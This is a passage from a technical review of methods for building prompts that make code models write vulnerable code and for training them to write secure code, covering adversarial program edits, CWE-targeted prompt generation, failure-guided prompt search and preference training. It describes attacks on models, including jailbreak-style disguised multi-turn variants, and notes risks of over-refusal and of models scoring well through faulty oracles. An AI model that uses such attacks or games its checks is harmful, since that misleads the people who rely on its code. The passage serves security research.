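P is the original program, θ is the small model's parameters, and u holds the replacement tokens. Each z<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the attack alters place i and 0 if it doesn't. The attack loss is low when the model predicts the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues set k to 5, so the attack could alter at most five places, for example by renaming a variable, inserting a print statement or adding a branch that never runs. The search needs access to the model's internals, so it takes little compute on a model with 48 million parameters but is impossible on a commercial model that users can reach only through an interface.

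The altered programs fooled the small model on 45% of 1,000 functions it had named correctly. The same programs fooled GPT-3.5 on 29% of the functions it had named correctly, and GPT-4 on 21%. An attacker could therefore run the compute-heavy search on a small model and reuse the altered programs against a large one.

The classical defence was adversarial training on altered programs, which often made models less accurate. Zhang and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they changed the prompt instead. Showing GPT-4 some altered programs with the correct names cut the attack's success rate to 15%. Telling it to undo the changes first cut the rate to 4%. GPT-4 had written that instruction from a description of the attack. This left little room for improvement, since GPT-4 also failed on about 5% of the unaltered functions with the same instruction. But this defence requires knowing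 which changes the attacker will make.

These results don't show how the same changes affect the security of generated code. Each function in this experiment has one correct name, so if a harmless change leads to a different name, the model has made a mistake. When the task is to write code, a changed prompt may lead to a completely different program that is just as secure, because a request for code has many correct answers. Checking whether the change did any harm therefore requires an oracle.

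Functional tests also don't show whether a prompt is useful for security training. Hossen and Hei (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, had GPT-4 add one to three misleading lines to Python exercises, such as an unused variable or a comment recommending the wrong approach. The share of problems solved fell by 12% to 34% for open models and by 3% to 24% for commercial ones, relative to each model's score on the original exercises. The exercises measured only functional correctness. In the `find_user` task, a misleading line could make the model return the wrong column from a secure query, which would count as a failure in their experiment but wouldn't be useful for security training. If the line instead made the model write an insecure query that returned the right row, the result would be useful for security training but would pass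 their tests.

Hossen and Hei also limited how much an altered prompt could differ from the original. They converted both prompts into vectors and capped the cosine distance between them at 0.1 for one set of exercises and 0.2 for the other. The average distance was only about 0.04. The cap keeps the prompt on the same subject, but it can't guarantee that the task stays the same, because adding "don't" to a long prompt may barely change its vector.

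### From a type of flaw to a prompt

Rules can only vary the tasks a developer already has, so they cannot turn a sorting exercise into a web page that might allow cross-site scripting. Xu and colleagues found that only about 0.7% of an ordinary set of coding instructions could trigger a CWE. They therefore used an auxiliary model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to write new tasks around each type of flaw.

In a hypothetical example involving cross-site scripting (CWE-79) in JavaScript, the auxiliary model first lists situations in which the flaw tends to arise. These might include comment sections, search pages that repeat the user's query, and error messages that display part of the web address.

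The method then picks ordinary instructions for the same language from an existing training set. One might be "Write a function that takes a list of product reviews and prints each one with its author's name." This instruction is safe because printing text to a terminal doesn't run it as code.

Next, the auxiliary model combines the two into a new task: "Build a small web application where customers can post product reviews. The product page should show each review with its author's name, newest first." A reviewer's text now ends up in other people's browsers. A natural but insecure answer would build the page like this:

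```javascript
page += "<li>" + review.author + ": " + review.text + "</li>";
```

A secure answer escapes the text first, so that the browser displays any script in a review instead of running it.

Xu and colleagues gave the auxiliary model detailed rules for this step. The task must sound realistic and be solvable in under 100 lines. It must not name or paraphrase the CWE, ask for vulnerable code, or tell the developer how to write safe or unsafe code. The auxiliary model drafts the task, checks the draft against these rules and revises it if necessary.

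A language model tends to write the same few tasks over and over, so Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 instructions per CWE with a high sampling temperature, which makes the output more random. They then grouped similar instructions and kept only the one at the centre of each group, leaving 2,000. In our example, dozens of review pages and comment sections might shrink to a handful, while an unusual task about error messages would remain. Generating the 10,000 instructions cost about 5 US dollars per CWE.

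The clustering made the set more varied, as the average similarity between instructions fell. But it happens before the target model has answered any of the prompts, so it can discard a very hard prompt and keep an easy one from the same group.

The hard prompts drew 25 times as much vulnerable code as the ordinary set, but most of the answers probably still contained no detected flaw. If the 0.7% figure comes from the same comparison, the new rate would be roughly 17%. A developer with a different target model can reuse the instructions and only has to generate and check new answers.

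### From flawed code to a prompt

Liu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started with Python code that contained a confirmed flaw, then asked an auxiliary model, DeepSeek-R1, to write a request that would lead to similar code. The starting code came from three kinds of source, and the analyser CodeGuru had to confirm a flaw in each snippet:

| Source | Snippets collected | Snippets confirmed | CWEs |
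|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software | 8,005 | 1,934 | 81 |
| Existing research datasets | 64,685 | 2,869 | 4 more |
| Code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to break a given security rule | 19,284 | 2,485 | 5 more |
| Total | 91,974 | 7,288 | 90 |

Most of the research data were 58,000 snippets that DeepSeek-R1 translated into Python, largely from C and C++. CodeGuru confirmed flaws in only 3% of them, perhaps because many typical C flaws involve direct access to memory, and Python manages memory automatically. The code written to break rules covered flaws missing from the public record, such as mistakes in configuring Amazon's cloud services.

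The confirmation rate for OSV is more worrying, because CodeGuru confirmed only 24% of the snippets even though all of them came from projects with a published vulnerability, in the version before the fix. Some of the others may be harmless on their own because the flaw depends on another file. But CodeGuru probably also missed many real flaws, so the prompts leave out the kinds of flaw it can't detect.

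Liu and colleagues turned the confirmed snippets into about 69,000 prompts, using three strategies:

- About 26,000 prompts describe a task whose solution is likely to contain the flaw. Some only state what the program should do, such as run a shell command, while others also require a risky method, such as `os.system`.
- About 21,000 prompts provide the beginning of a harmless program and ask the model to complete it. In one example, the code creates folders for database backups and copies in a script, and the most obvious way to finish the job gives the files overly broad permissions.
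- About 21,000 prompts provide code that is already flawed and ask for a change to it. One such prompt contains a class for browser cookies that by default allows them to travel over unencrypted connections.

Completion and editing prompts are valuable because programmers often use code models on existing files, but failures on editing prompts are harder to interpret. If the user asks for one new method and the model returns the whole class with an insecure default unchanged, the analyser will report a flaw that the user wrote. Liu and colleagues call such prompts "pseudo-attacks" and neither encouraged nor excluded them. A model trained on them may learn to repair code that nobody asked it to touch. Many users would welcome a repaired cookie setting, but an unrequested change can also break other parts of a program that rely on the old behaviour.

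The 69,000 prompts are also less varied than their number suggests, because each snippet accounts for about nine of them. To limit repetition, Liu and colleagues had the auxiliary model write its prompts for a snippet over several turns, asking each time for something different from before.

Liu and colleagues then added about 11,000 single-turn and 5,000 multi-turn variants that disguise the purpose of a seed prompt. The variants use fixed templates, automated search, or conversations that approach the goal gradually. Disguise matters mainly when a request is openly suspicious and the model might otherwise refuse it, which is not the case for an honest request for a review page. They developed the variants against Llama-3.3-70B but trained versions of Qwen2.5, so some variants may have been easy for the trained models.

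Wu and colleagues added a step between code and prompt, in which Gemini-2.5-Pro proposed several software projects where code like each flawed snippet might appear. For example, code that builds an SQL query by joining strings could belong to a login service, an administration page or a reporting tool. They then picked one of five programming languages at random and had the model write a task for that project and language. This produced 24,000 prompts for 24 CWEs. The projects add variety, but the randomly chosen language will sometimes be a poor match for the vulnerability, such as JavaScript for a task meant to provoke a memory error.

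*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li et al., 2026) also starts from real vulnerabilities. A language model repairs the code, and the method then generates varied prompts that imply the security requirement without stating it. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) generates training code directly from a CWE description. In one version, a general model writes a deliberately flawed example and then repairs it. This is simpler, but the target model may never make the mistakes that a general model produces on request.

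### Requests that ask for the flaw

Asking for insecure code is an easy way to write a prompt with a very high failure rate, but training on such a prompt teaches the model something different from training on an innocent one.

With the review page, a secure program can do everything the user asked for. The model only has to learn to prefer it over an insecure program that looks the same to the user. By contrast, one of Liu and colleagues' explicit prompts asks for an email client that works with old servers and requires an encryption method that is no longer safe. No secure program can meet that requirement. The model can follow the instruction, ignore part of it or refuse. Following it earns no reward in Liu and colleagues' training, so such prompts teach the model when to overrule the user.

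Developers sometimes want the model to refuse. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks for a function that sends an email and adds, "Ensure security measures are not considered." The trained model refuses. But an administrator who is stuck with an old mail server has a legitimate reason to ask for old encryption, and a model trained on many such prompts may learn to refuse any request that contains the word "legacy". The model would probably be more useful if it wrote the client, restricted the old method to that one server and explained the risk. An analyser would still flag that answer, so the reward would be zero.

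The line between the two kinds of prompt isn't always clear. One of Liu and colleagues' examples of an implicit request includes an instruction to log a cloud access key's identifier, even though exposing sensitive information is the flaw that the prompt targets. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by forbidding requests for vulnerable code. Developers who want both kinds could label them separately, so that they can reward a clear warning on one kind without also rewarding refusals on the other.

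### Searching for wordings that make the target fail

The methods described so far involve writing each prompt once and then testing it on the target model. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the target's failures to guide the search for prompts. The resulting prompts were used to improve a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request, but the prompts could also serve as training data.

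A language model wrote harmless tasks based on examples from MITRE's CWE database. Any mention of attacks or CWEs was removed, and phrases asking for properly sanitized input were even added. A task was kept only if the target model's answer triggered a Semgrep rule. For each of 25 common CWEs, this produced 20 tasks, ten for the search and ten for evaluation.

A language model then reworded each of the search tasks again and again, starting each time from the latest accepted version. If x is the current prompt and x′ is the rewording, the method accepts x′ with probability

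$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p_{\mathrm{fail}}(x')}{p_{\mathrm{fail}}(x)}\right),$$

where p<sub>fail</sub> is the share of the target's answers that contain a detected flaw. If the current prompt fails 40% of the time, a rewording that fails 60% of the time is always accepted, and one that fails 30% of the time still has a 75% chance. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way to draw samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. Accepting some easier prompts stops the search from getting stuck on a single phrase. And because each rewording starts from the last accepted one, the prompts can move much further from the original than 32 separate paraphrases would.

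The procedure takes a lot of computation. Einstein and colleagues sampled answers until the variance of their estimate of p<sub>fail</sub> fell below 0.015, which can take up to 16 programs per prompt. With 250 starting prompts and 35 steps each, one target model can require up to 140,000 programs. Each estimate still has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so the method will often treat a small chance difference between estimates as real.

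For simplicity, the acceptance formula also treats all fluent prompts as equally likely to come from a user, so the search does not favour prompts that programmers would normally write. It also assumes that the language model is as likely to reword x into x′ as x′ into x, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The prompts are therefore best seen as a varied collection of failures rather than an accurate sample of those users would encounter.

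The search produced 80,000 prompts. This total probably covers all ten models in the study, since 32 prompts for each of 250 starting points gives 8,000 per model. It may also include repeats, because the search keeps the old prompt whenever it rejects a rewording.

On the 250 evaluation tasks, frontier models wrote code with a detected flaw 23% of the time on average, even when the instructions asked for secure code and named the relevant weaknesses. In 12.7% of cases, the code was flawed but still passed its tests. The tasks were harmless requests, but Einstein and colleagues had selected them because they caused failures, so 23% isn't an estimate of how often the models fail on everyday work.

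### Judging a set of hard prompts

The most important measure is how often the current target fails. The best failure rate depends on the training method. Some methods compare several answers to the same prompt and learn only if some are secure and others aren't. If a model fails with probability p and writes n answers, the chance of getting both kinds is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

With eight answers, the chance of getting both a pass and a failure is 99% for a prompt that fails half the time, but only 15% for one that fails 2% or 98% of the time. A method that repairs flawed answers, like that of Xu and colleagues, can also use a prompt that always fails, if the model can fix its own code. Measured failure rates also become outdated as the model improves. Liu and colleagues dropped some prompts partway through training because the model was already passing them more than 70% of the time.

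A high failure rate is of little use if all the failures are alike, so developers also count the CWEs in the set. Liu and colleagues' set covers 90 CWEs, 3.3 times as many as the next-broadest dataset they compared. However, it contains fewer than 90 distinct kinds of mistake, because CodeGuru often attaches several CWE numbers to one mistake. It labels a single command injection as CWE-77, CWE-78 and CWE-88, and a file that the program never closes as both CWE-400 and CWE-664. The balance of prompts across CWEs also matters. Xu and colleagues kept the same number of prompts for each CWE, whereas prompts based on collected code tend to reflect whatever is common in that code. Unclosed files, which are usually less dangerous than command injection, were among the most frequent flaws in Liu and colleagues' collection.

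Prompts should also resemble what programmers write. Otherwise the model may learn to write secure code only when a request looks like a test. The methods above mostly rely on a language model to judge realism, and it may rate prompts in its own style as realistic. A better check would be to mix synthetic prompts with real ones and see whether programmers can tell them apart. If they can easily, the model being trained may be able to as well.

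A good prompt also makes the risky operation necessary. Xu and colleagues describe a request for a Python program that lists the files in a folder. The program could allow command injection if the folder's name comes from the user, but the model may write a program that lists one fixed folder. The analyser then finds nothing wrong, and the model doesn't learn how to handle the user's input. Stating in the prompt that the user chooses the folder would prevent this.

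Finally, training prompts must not overlap with evaluation prompts. Liu and colleagues excluded code from several benchmarks before generating any prompts. They then compared the finished prompts with their test sets using min-hash, a fast way to estimate how many short stretches of text two documents share, and it flagged none. However, min-hash compares wording rather than meaning, so it can miss paraphrases. For example, "Show the visitor's name from the web address" and "Greet users with the value of the name parameter" share almost no text, but they describe the same task and can lead to the same flaw.

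Einstein and colleagues instead set aside half of their tasks before the search began, which keeps rewordings of a training task out of the evaluation. But both halves cover the same 25 CWEs and come from the same generator, and Semgrep detects the flaws in both. A good result on the held-out half therefore shows that an improvement extends to new tasks of the same kind. To test whether it extends to other flaws, developers would have to leave some CWEs out of the search.

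## Mixing hard prompts with ordinary coding tasks

Hard prompts show where a model fails, but a developer still has to turn those failures into training examples. One way is to write a secure answer to each prompt and train the model to reproduce it. Another is to build a preference pair, made up of a secure and an insecure answer to the same prompt, and train the model to favour the secure one. Both answers solve the same problem, so their remaining differences are likely to concern security, as *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) argues. That paper's method trains one copy of a model on secure code and another on insecure code, then shifts the original model's weights along the difference between the copies. Xu and colleagues train the model directly on the pairs.

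Training on hard prompts alone can damage a model. In the earlier request for a web page of product reviews, the secure answer escapes each customer's text. If every preferred answer in the training set escapes text, the model may start doing so everywhere. A program that prints reviews to a terminal would then display `Salt & Pepper` as `Salt &amp; Pepper`. The training loss wouldn't rise, because the set has no examples where escaping is wrong.

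Developers therefore add utility data, ordinary coding tasks that help the model keep its general ability. The mixed objective is a weighted sum of the loss on the hard prompts and the loss on the utility data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mix}}(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim D_{\mathrm{hard}}}\left[\ell(\theta;d)\right]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim D_{\mathrm{util}}}\left[\ell(\theta;d)\right]$$

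Here ℓ is the loss on one training example d, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the model trains only on hard prompts. If a developer shuffles the two sets together and weights every example equally, as Xu and colleagues do, λ is the share of hard examples in the mixture.

### Building pairs from the target's own answers

Xu and colleagues take both halves of each security pair from the target model. They sample several answers to each hard prompt and run the static analyser on them. When it finds a flaw, they give the target its own code, the CWE and the analyser's message, and ask it to explain the alert, plan a fix and write out the complete program without unrelated changes. They sample several repairs and keep those that the analyser passes. This works because a model can often repair a flaw when given a description of it, even if it makes the mistake when given only the original request.

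Training on the target model's own code limits how far the model shifts from its usual way of writing. Pairs made for another model may allow a larger shift, which may explain why the Qwen model in Wu and colleagues' comparison got so much worse at ordinary programming.

A repair starts from the flawed program, so it is more likely to perform the same risky operation safely. Sampling several answers and using a clean one as the preferred half would take less computation, but the clean answer may have avoided the operation, like the earlier program that lists one fixed folder.

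Xu and colleagues filter the model's repairs to remove near-duplicates, code with syntax errors, very short answers, and answers with phrases such as "remain unchanged", which suggest that the model skipped part of the program. None of these filters checks whether the repaired program still works as intended, so a repair that drops a feature can become a preferred answer. A repair with a flaw that the analyser misses can also become one.

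*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) takes its pairs from a stronger model instead. GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs, covering 431 CWEs. CodeQL or Bandit found security issues in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. One round of corrections reduced this to 12.7% and three rounds to 9.4%, but the extra rounds made the code needlessly complicated. They also didn't improve the model trained on the data. StarCoder2-7B solved 36.5% of the problems in HumanEvalX, a set of ordinary programming tasks, when trained on the data corrected three times, compared with 38.9% when trained on the data corrected once. It also wrote slightly more insecure code after training on the data corrected three times.

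### Pairs for ordinary prompts

Xu and colleagues wrote each hard prompt by adapting an ordinary one, and they use the ordinary prompt to build a second kind of pair. For the review page, the two pairs might look like this:

| | Security pair | Ordinary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Build a web application where customers can post reviews | Write a function that prints a list of reviews |
| Preferred answer | A page that escapes the reviews | A function that prints the reviews as they are |
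| Rejected answer | A page that inserts the reviews unescaped | The page that escapes the reviews |

The repaired page is the preferred answer in one pair and the rejected answer in the other. Training on both pairs teaches the model to use the fix when the task requires it.

The ordinary pair is fairly easy, though. The prompt asks for a function that prints to a terminal, so the model could learn to reject the web page simply because it is a web page, whether or not it uses escaping. A pair contrasting plain printing with needlessly escaped printing would target the side effect more precisely.

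Not every ordinary pair is equally useful, so Xu and colleagues select them by training dynamics, meaning how the model's probabilities change during training. They first train a copy of the target on the security pairs alone for 1,000 steps and save a checkpoint every 100 steps. At each checkpoint they compute the average log-probability per token of an answer y to a prompt x:

$$r(x,y,\theta)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

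They then look for ordinary answers that become less likely as the repaired code becomes more likely. With x<sub>n</sub> and y<sub>n</sub> for the ordinary prompt and answer, and x<sub>v</sub> and y<sub>f</sub> for the hard prompt and the repaired code, the influence score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}=\tau\Big(\big[r(x_n,y_n,\theta_t)\big]_{t=1}^{T},\ \big[-r(x_v,y_f,\theta_t)\big]_{t=1}^{T}\Big).$$

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares the two sequences at every pair of checkpoints. It counts the pairs in which both move in the same direction, subtracts those in which they move in opposite directions, and divides by the total number of pairs. For example, over four checkpoints the repaired code's average log-probability might rise from −0.90 to −0.80, −0.72 and −0.65, while the ordinary answer's falls from −0.50 to −0.55 and −0.62, then rises to −0.60. The minus sign turns the first sequence into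 a falling one, so the two sequences agree in five of the six comparisons and disagree in one. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This ordinary answer mostly lost probability while the model learned the fix, so it is a good candidate for protection.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues kept the two highest-scoring ordinary pairs for each security pair, then dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of those. They also tried a score that measured only how steadily the ordinary answer lost probability, without reference to the repaired code. With this score, the trained model wrote vulnerable code 27.1% of the time, compared with 23.0% with the original score, while its utility score barely changed.

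### The SimPO loss

Xu and colleagues train on both kinds of pair with a preference loss that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, designed for language models in general. For a preferred answer y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>l</sub>, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

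where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The constant β sets how strongly a difference in average log-probability affects the loss, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, one security pair could give these values:

| Situation | Average log-probability of the fix | Average log-probability of the flawed code | Value inside σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 1.39 |
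| Both equally likely | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| After training | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Both unlikely | −1.5 | −2.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

Before training, the model typically gives each token of the flawed code a probability of about 55% and each token of the fix about 41%. The first row of the calculation is 2 × (−0.9) − 2 × (−0.6) − 0.5 = −1.1, and −log σ(−1.1) is about 1.39. Training raises the probability of the fix and lowers that of the flawed code, and the loss drops to 0.40. The pair also has less influence on further updates, because the gradient is proportional to 1 − σ, which falls from 0.75 to 0.33.

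The last row of the table shows that the loss can be just as low when both programs have become unlikely, because it depends only on the difference between the two averages. The model may by then be writing something else, such as broken code. Meng and colleagues warn that a model's output could in principle degenerate this way, although they did not see it happen with well-chosen settings. They also found that a larger margin tends to lower the probability of the preferred answers, and that too large a margin reduces quality. They recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Xu and colleagues used a β of 1.5 and a γ of 0.5.

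Averaging log-probabilities over tokens matters for security because a fix often adds code. If the average is −0.6 per token, a flawed program of 100 tokens totals −60 and a repaired program of 120 tokens totals −72. A loss based on totals would push the model to favour the longer program just to make up for its length. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, a Mistral model produced long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

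Direct preference optimization (DPO), an older and widely used method, instead compares each answer's probability with its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO needs no frozen copy, which cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% in Meng and colleagues' tests. But the copy limits how far the model drifts during training, so SimPO depends more on varied data and small training steps. Xu and colleagues' preference pairs worked with four preference losses, reducing vulnerable code from 40.8% to 25.4% with SimPO and to 34.7% with DPO. They searched extensively only for SimPO's settings, which biases the comparison in its favour.

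### Results on security and general ability

Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on 694 tasks from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests from Meta, in C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python. The table gives the share of answers with a detected flaw. For the middle column, they trained the same models on SafeCoder's collection of past security fixes:

| Model | Before training | Trained on SafeCoder's data | Trained on Xu and colleagues' data |
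|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0% | 40.3% | 26.0% |

The paper describes its models as "25.2% to 35.4% more secure" than those trained on SafeCoder's data, which is a relative figure. In absolute terms, the share of vulnerable answers was about 11 percentage points lower for Phi-3-mini and 14 for CodeLlama. The advantage varied by programming language. CodeLlama wrote vulnerable Java 26.9% of the time after training on the new pairs and 54.7% after training on SafeCoder's data, but its rates for Python were almost equal, at 20.0% and 19.7%.

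The models kept their general coding ability. On MXEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks in several languages, Phi-3-mini's score rose from 40.5% to 44.0% and CodeLlama's from 34.5% to 39.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the security tasks are useful practice because they are more complex than typical training tasks.

Their dataset has about seven times as many examples as SafeCoder's, so size could explain part of the gain in security. To test this, they trained on a random subset of their data the same size as SafeCoder's. In this smaller evaluation, 28.9% of the code generated after training on the subset was vulnerable, compared with 33.1% for SafeCoder's data and 25.0% for their full dataset. The quality of the pairs therefore seems to account for about half of the advantage. The ordinary pairs didn't cause it, because 34.4% of the code was still vulnerable when they were added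 to SafeCoder's data. They did raise the general ability score from 43.4% to 46.1%.

The method also reduced vulnerable code in three other models, by 7 to 12 points. General ability rose in two of them and fell by about one point in Phi-4-mini. The result for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B looks unreliable because the model solved 60% of a set of Java problems before training but only 11% of the Python ones, which is implausible for a coding model and suggests a fault in the test set-up.

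All five models are small and date from 2023 to early 2025. They started with far more flaws than current frontier models probably would, which makes large reductions easier. The static analyser that scored the answers appears to be the same one that selected the training pairs, so its blind spots affect both the training and the scores. Even by this measure, CodeLlama still wrote vulnerable code in about a quarter of its answers.

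Broad data may help with kinds of flaw that the training set leaves out. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* tested this by removing from its 10,000 training pairs every CWE that appeared in two of its benchmarks. StarCoder2-7B then wrote insecure code on 16.6% of one benchmark, compared with 11.4% after training on the full set and 56.3% before training. SafeCoder's models did worse on unfamiliar CWEs. But CWEs overlap, so the remaining pairs may have taught some of the same fixes under other CWE numbers.

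### Choosing how much ordinary data to add

In the most useful experiment for choosing a mixture, Xu and colleagues kept the security pairs fixed and used 10%, 30% or 70% of the available ordinary pairs, chosen either at random or by influence score. They used smaller random test sets, so the figures don't match those in the main results. On similar tests before training, Phi-3-mini had a vulnerable-code rate of 40.8% and a utility score of 42.8%.

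| Ratio of ordinary pairs used | Selection | Vulnerable code | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Random | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| 0.1 | By influence | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| 0.3 | Random | 32.8% | 41.8% |
| 0.3 | By influence | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| 0.7 | Random | 30.9% | 47.3% |
| 0.7 | By influence | 25.6% | 45.1% |

The models trained with the least ordinary data wrote vulnerable code in only 6% of answers, by far the lowest rate, but they solved just 12% to 15% of ordinary tasks, about a third of what the model could solve before training. Much of their apparent security probably comes from code that doesn't work.

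The utility score recovered almost completely as the ratio of ordinary data rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Beyond that point, more ordinary data didn't make the model less secure. With influence-based selection, going from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the utility score by 3 points and reduced vulnerable code by 2 points. The drop in vulnerable code could be chance, since apparently similar models score from 23.0% to 25.6% in different tables of the paper.

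These ratios are shares of the available ordinary pairs, not of the training mixture. If a developer had 5,000 security pairs and 10,000 ordinary pairs, a ratio of 0.1 would add 1,000 ordinary pairs and give λ = 0.83. Ratios of 0.3 and 0.7 would give λ = 0.63 and λ = 0.42. The same ratios would give different values of λ with a different number of available pairs, so another project can't copy 0.7 and expect the same mixture.

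A safer approach is to train with several mixtures, rule out any that make the model worse at ordinary tasks than it was before, and choose the most secure of the rest. Here, only the two models at 0.7 remain, and the one trained with influence-based selection is more secure. Its utility is about 2 points lower than with random selection, but its rate of vulnerable code is 5 points lower. A better test would measure the share of answers that are both secure and functional on the same prompts.

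*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* found the same danger but used a different safeguard. Its loss compares the two programs only on the tokens where they differ, and an extra term, with a weight of only 0.05, trains the model to reproduce the rest of the secure program. Without this term, StarCoder2-7B's insecure code fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, but its HumanEvalX score dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%. The paper attributes this to the model writing broken or incoherent code, in which an analyser finds nothing to report. When the loss compared whole programs instead of only the differing tokens, insecure code rose to 32.0%.

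A developer can also change the number of security examples. *SecPI* (2026), a method for teaching reasoning models to consider security, compared training sets of 11% to 100% of the full size. Security improved sharply with the smaller sets and then levelled off. The paper recommends either a fairly small set or a large one, which suggests that sizes in between balanced security and functionality less well. Once security has levelled off, extra effort may do more good on ordinary tasks.

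### Repairing code at generation time

Instead of changing the model, a developer can check each program as the model writes it and ask for repairs until the check passes. This avoids the risk that training will damage the model. Xu and colleagues tried it with an untrained Phi-3-mini and a static analyser:

| Method | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 repair attempts | 31.4% |
| Up to 5 repair attempts | 26.3% |
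| Up to 10 repair attempts | 19.4% |
| Training, without repair | 25.0% |

The untrained model needed about five attempts to match the trained one, and with ten it did better. But retrying means running the analyser on every request, and a difficult request can take several more model calls. A programmer waiting for an editor to complete a line would notice the delay. Training takes a lot of computation at the start, but afterwards the model answers at its normal speed.

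The comparison leaves out whether the repaired programs still worked. It also relies on an analyser to decide when a program is secure.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang et al., 2026) introduced FALCON, which instead attacks the program and reports what happened. A language model writes five to ten short scripts, called probes, that run the code with malicious inputs. For the earlier `read_note` function, a probe could place a secret file outside Ana's folder and then request it through a path containing `../`. FALCON runs each probe in an isolated environment and records the results. It then applies fixed rules to detect evidence of a violation, such as the secret appearing in the output, and a language model judges the cases that the rules can't settle. If the attack succeeds, the coding model receives a counterexample, which is evidence that the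 code is not secure. It consists of the input, the record of the run and an explanation.

A probe can produce false evidence, for example by opening the secret file itself or by replacing the function under test. FALCON checks for this before and after each run. In tests on whole repositories, it rejected 11% of the probes.

Le and colleagues compared FALCON with three other kinds of feedback on CWEval. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each program and repaired it over five rounds. Hidden tests then measured the share of programs that were both secure and functional. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

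| Feedback | Share the method itself rated secure | Share that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Judging model that reads the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Tests with expected outputs written by the attacking model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The judging model rated many more programs secure even though no more of them passed. The attacking model's own tests did no better, perhaps because some of their expected outputs were wrong. CWEval has only 119 tasks, so the loss of 1.7 points is two programs and could be chance, while the gain with FALCON is 30 programs.

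CodeQL's small gain gives reason to doubt the earlier comparison with training. When an analyser both guides repairs and scores them, five repair attempts can look as good as training without making many more programs secure. The same doubt applies to the trained model, because an analyser also chose its training pairs.

Counterexamples helped less in larger projects. On SusVibes, where coding agents edit existing Python repositories, FALCON raised the share of tasks that passed the security tests by only 3 to 5 points, averaged over three agent programs. The best of the four models reached about 25%. The share that passed the functional tests rose slightly for every model. Like other checks that run exploits, FALCON can miss flaws and takes more computation than a static analyser. Most of the improvement on the smaller benchmarks came in the first two rounds, so a developer could stop early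 to save some of that computation.

The same feedback can guide training. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with rewards from different security checks and tested it on held-out tasks. It wrote secure, functional code 68.7% of the time with FALCON's reward and 57.1% with a static analyser's. To save computation, they generated the probes once, before training started. The model might therefore learn to resist those specific attacks, though the held-out tests show that it learned more than how to resist them.

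A trained model makes fewer mistakes, so it should need fewer rounds of repair, and repair can catch some of the mistakes that remain. A developer who runs a repair loop can also save each flawed draft and its repair as a new preference pair. Pairs backed by counterexamples would be more trustworthy than pairs based only on an analyser's verdict, because the developer could confirm that the attack works on the draft and fails on the repair.

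## Reinforcement learning on hard prompts

Preference pairs stay the same throughout training, while the model's mistakes change. Given the earlier request for a page of product reviews, the model might at first insert both the review and the author's name unescaped, so a stored pair contrasts that page with one that escapes both. Partway through training, the model may start to escape the review but not the name. No stored pair contains that page, so the training data don't address the new mistake directly.

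In reinforcement learning, the model writes several new answers to each prompt during training. An oracle scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The half-repaired page gets a low score as soon as the model writes it. Developers don't need a correct answer to each prompt, only an oracle that can recognize one. But they have to generate and check code throughout training, and the model must already produce a good answer some of the time. The model can also discover answers that score well only because the oracle is faulty.

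The answers are new, but developers usually collect the prompts before training, so the attack still happens only once.

Liu and colleagues trained their PurpCode models this way, using the hard prompts they had generated from flawed Python code. They started from general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and trained each in two stages.

### Learning rules from verified reasoning

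The first stage, rule learning, is supervised. It uses 12,000 hard coding prompts, 8,000 malicious requests, 8,000 ordinary coding tasks and 4,000 questions about security. The model writes eight answers to each prompt using a list of allowed and forbidden content, a checklist of reasoning steps and, for hard coding prompts, hints about the flaws that the prompt is likely to provoke. It won't have this help later. For example, when asked to load a YAML file, the model should mention improper input validation in its reasoning and choose `yaml.safe_load`.

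Oracles then check the answers. The analyser CodeGuru looks for flaws in code, tests check the ordinary tasks, and a judging model checks the responses to malicious requests and questions. If any of the eight answers passes, Liu and colleagues keep one that passed and train the model to reproduce its reasoning and code. The training example omits the hints, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rule without them.

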